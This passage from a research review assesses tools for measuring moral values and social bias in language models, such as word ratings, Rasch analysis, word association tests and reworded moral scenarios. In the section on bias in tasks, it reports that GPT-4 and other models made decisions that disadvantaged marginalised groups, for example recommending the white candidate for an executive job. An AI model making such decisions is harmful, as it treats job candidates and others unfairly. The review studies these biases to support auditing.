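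The formula treats a response habit as a constant that raises or lowers every rating. If a model instead exaggerates its ratings in both directions, as Combs and colleagues found with EPA ratings, the analysis would count the exaggeration as a particular view of each word. Exaggeration probably explains only a small part of the result, however. If the models' degrees of exaggeration had a standard deviation of 30%, it would account for about 3 of the 16.9 percentage points (0.3² × 32.1%). The low figure for valence, on which the models agree most about the words, also suggests that exaggeration was limited.

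Models differ in how they rate particular words, but Kriegmair and Wulff found that models' general rating tendencies were unusually large for morality. A difference between two models' average moral ratings is therefore weak evidence of different moral views, and an auditor should compare how the models rank words instead.

### Response scales that work differently for models

Rasch analysis is another way to separate the rater from the thing being rated. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, applied it to ratings of social media comments by nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Human annotators had already rated the comments on ten questions, from whether a comment was disrespectful to whether it called for genocide. For two neighbouring answers, such as "agree" and "strongly agree", the analysis assumes that

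log(*p<sub>k</sub>* / *p*<sub>k−1</sub>) = θ − δ − α − τ<sub>k</sub>

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the probability of the more hateful answer and *p*<sub>k−1</sub> that of the one below it. The comment's hatefulness is θ, and δ is how much hatefulness the question requires. The rater's severity is α, which in this analysis means a reluctance to call things hateful, and τ<sub>k</sub> is the extra step needed to reach the higher answer. If θ is 1, δ is 0.5 and τ<sub>k</sub> is 0, a rater with a severity of 0 has a 62% chance of choosing the more hateful of the two answers. For a rater with a severity of 1, the chance is 38%. The two raters may agree completely about which comments are worse.

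Models and people ranked the comments similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.916. But the models had a relatively higher threshold than people for saying that a comment dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. Across a larger set of 33 models, more capable models tended to have a higher threshold for calling comments hateful (a correlation of 0.52).

On those three questions, the steps between answers were also out of order, which usually means that raters skip some of the middle answers. The models still agreed well with one another about violence, so agreement between models does not guarantee that the scale works as intended. People had also used the five answers to the genocide question so poorly that the original researchers reduced them to two.

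Sachdeva and Boudol studied whole comments, so their figures do not apply directly to single words. But a seven-point scale from kind to cruel relies on the same assumption about evenly ordered steps. Auditors could test that assumption by running the same analysis on word ratings from models and people.

### Small changes of wording and large changes of meaning

A model can also give good ratings by recognising familiar phrases. For *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 moral scenarios from earlier research and changed their meaning by altering a few words, or even one letter. They asked 374 Americans and four models to rate the original or reworded actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and warned both the people and the models that odd words were not mistakes.

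| Change | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Closing the lift on an elderly neighbour → mosquito | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |

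All four models' ratings of the original scenarios correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher, but the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64 for the reworded scenarios. People's ratings changed by an average of 2.20 points after the rewording. The models' ratings changed less, by 0.42 points for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.25 for Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on the results of psychology experiments.

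Some of the human shift reflects confusion. A man who "blocked his wife from leaving earth" got an average of −0.06 with a very wide spread, so people disagreed about how to judge him. Confusion is a less likely explanation for the examples about prisoners and cats. All four models are also old by the standards of late 2026, and a newer model might well distinguish "shame" from "shave".

The result matters for word tasks because these tasks remove the context in which such errors appear. GPT-4o-mini might rate "shame" and "shave" sensibly as single words and still fail to distinguish them in a sentence. Schröder and colleagues' findings are a good reason to doubt Kriegmair and Wulff's suggestion that a model's ratings of so many words in effect show how it would evaluate almost any situation.

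### Whether repeated answers stand for a person or a population

Psychologists test samples of people, but it is unclear what a sample of a language model would be. Xiang and colleagues compare 100 runs of Llama with 100 people, which treats the runs as a population. Jung and colleagues treat each model as one person and its runs as repeated measurements of that person, and Kriegmair and Wulff do much the same. Bai and colleagues treat each prompt to GPT-4 as an individual when they relate the model's associations to its decisions.

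The choice affects what a statistically significant result means. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-30B had an average bias of 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is close to zero, but it was highly significant because the model had answered more than a thousand times. The test shows that this model's average under these prompts is not exactly zero. More runs would make the result more significant without making the bias larger or more widespread.

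Assigning personas to the runs makes them look more like a population, but the personas may not differ from each other in the same way people do. Oldenhof and colleagues asked people and models to rate Straattaal, a Dutch street language, and Standard Dutch from negative to positive. The gap between the two ratings differed by about 21 points between users and non-users of Straattaal, but by 68 points when models answered as members of the two groups. Models told to answer as Straattaal users even rated Straattaal more positively than Standard Dutch.

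Treating each model as a person also has a drawback, because there are few models and many are closely related. Four of the 17 in Jung and colleagues' study were sizes of Gemma 3, and Centaur is a modified Llama. Models also may not differ in the ways people do. Kirgis compared the foundation scores of 21 models and found that loyalty, authority and sanctity were correlated, as the theory predicts. Care and fairness were not, and care was closely related to authority and sanctity. Kirgis thinks this may be because every developer tries to prevent toxic output, whatever other values its models express.

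Researchers can fairly compare the average of a model's repeated runs with a human average, but not the spread of those runs with the spread of human opinion, because the runs are best understood as neither a person nor a population.

### Bias in representations and bias in tasks

Researchers on social bias have long distinguished intrinsic bias, which lies in a model's internal representations, from extrinsic or task-level bias, which appears when the model performs a task, such as answering a question or recommending a candidate. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* cites several studies where the two did not always correlate. A model whose embeddings placed women closer to housework was not reliably more biased in its tasks. Moral values read from a model's embeddings may likewise fail to predict how it behaves in tasks.

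Those studies measured intrinsic bias from the models' internal numbers. Word associations are a kind of output, so they might predict other output better. Bai and colleagues tested this by asking models to make decisions. In one test, the model wrote short profiles of a Black and a white job candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the white candidate for the executive job. Across all eight models, decisions disadvantaged the marginalised group for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the bias was weaker than in the word pairings.

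The researchers then had GPT-4 take an association test and make a decision in the same prompt. The odds of a discriminatory decision were 2.68 times as high when the test showed maximum bias as when it showed none. If the chance was 50% with no bias, it would be about 73% with maximum bias. Scores from embeddings predicted the decisions less well. But OpenAI does not publish GPT-4's embeddings, so the researchers used those of a separate OpenAI model, which could easily be worse at predicting GPT-4's decisions.

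The link between associations and decisions also has a simpler explanation. A model that has just written "black" after a list of unpleasant words still has that list in its prompt when it makes the decision, and it may continue the pattern. The researchers combined the tasks to pair each association score with a decision, as one would for a human participant. Running the tasks in separate conversations and comparing the averages for different stereotypes would remove this problem.

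Some of the decisions were also nearly association tests themselves. In one, the model had to choose which of two preschoolers, one Black and one white, should draw "painful" and which should draw "joyful". The hiring decisions are more informative because they resemble a task a company might give a model.

The form of the decision also affected GPT-4's bias, which was smaller when it judged one person at a time than when it chose between two. For example, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science. A biased association may therefore matter most when a model has to compare people.

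### Associations with a Dutch street language

Oldenhof and colleagues gave people and models closely matched tests, one of word association and one of direct rating. The tests covered Standard Dutch and Straattaal, which mixes Dutch with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English, such as *doekoe* for "money". In the word association test, the models had to pair words from the two varieties with names such as Mohamed or Thomas. In the direct task, they rated each variety on a small semantic differential, a set of scales between opposites such as "without migration background" and "with migration background".

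| | Bias on the word association test | Difference between the varieties on the migration scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 34 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.55 | 44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 | 41 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.05 | −18 |

In people, scores on an Implicit Association Test barely correlated with the direct ratings (0.19), and scores on the word association test did not correlate significantly with those ratings. In models, scores on the word association test correlated with the ratings at 0.58 when the prompt did not name the groups, and more strongly when it did.

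That figure counts each model's answers under three persona instructions as separate cases, and an instruction to answer as a Straattaal user could produce agreement by lowering both scores at once. But the scores still agree when each model counts only once, since ranking the seven models by the averages in the table gives a correlation of 0.82. The correlations for people were probably low partly because nearly everyone made the same association, which leaves few differences to correlate.

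The researchers suggest that people have separate automatic and deliberate processes, while in a model both tests may draw on the same learned associations. If so, calling a model's word associations "implicit" is misleading. Even in people, the word association test did not seem to measure automatic reactions. When 40 people took it, they sorted the words perfectly by stereotype in 100 of 160 attempts, which suggests they had noticed the two categories and sorted the words to match.

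The agreement between the two tests is some evidence that both are valid, but it may only show that some models encode more information about Dutch society than others. Straattaal did develop among young people from migrant families, so a model's association between it and the name Mohamed may reflect that fact, a stereotype or both. Moral associations, such as the one between "divorce" and "sin", are ambiguous in the same way.

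### From moral associations to moral choices

Research on social bias can only suggest what to expect for morality. Xiang and colleagues mapped Llama's moral associations but did not compare them with its moral choices, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences they found between models predict behaviour.

The closest evidence comes from Liu and colleagues' Chinese study, in which models' judgments of words often disagreed with their choices in matching scenarios. But the study used direct questions about words, not word associations. Yu and colleagues' steering experiments provide causal evidence that moral directions inside a model affect its answers, but mostly its answers to questionnaires.

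A direct test could use a single model. For each of several hundred concepts, researchers could collect the model's free associations and compute a moral score from them. In separate conversations, they could ask the model for advice in ordinary situations involving the same concepts, without mentioning morality. They would then check whether concepts with more negative scores led to more disapproving advice, after accounting for valence. Each model would provide hundreds of data points, whereas Jung and colleagues, who compared whole models, had only 16.

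The table lists the evidence on whether each tool is valid for language models. It marks cases where the only relevant evidence comes from people or from how the tool works.

| Tool | Reliability | Agreement with other measures | Separation from valence | Prediction of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questionnaires | Fair when questions are rephrased, poor when answer options are reversed (Jung and colleagues) | Modest correlations with tests of prejudice, in the expected directions (Jung and colleagues) | No clear evidence | Weak or negative links with advice and other tasks (Jung and colleagues) |
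| Moral dictionaries | Same text always gets the same score | In people, links with questionnaires for some foundations only | Poor for the eMFD's virtue and vice scores, which measure emotional tone | No clear evidence |
| Free association | Depends on temperature; rare responses unstable | Weak agreement with the eMFD and with the model's own activations | Partial in people's data; no clear evidence for models | No clear evidence |
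| Word association test | Scores rise when the prompt names the groups (Oldenhof and colleagues) | Good agreement with direct ratings in seven models (Oldenhof and colleagues) | Poor by design where the word lists are simply pleasant and unpleasant | GPT-4's pairings predicted its decisions in the same prompt (Bai and colleagues) |
| Semantic differential and other word ratings | Runs vary little, but models differ in how they use the scale | Moderate to strong correlations with people's ratings | Poor on a good–bad scale; needs a separate moral scale | Open question (Kriegmair and Wulff) |
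| Semantic directions | Depend on the words or examples chosen | Moderate correlations with people's ratings | Partial; some moral directions overlap with other kinds of value | Steering shifts questionnaire answers; little evidence on choices |
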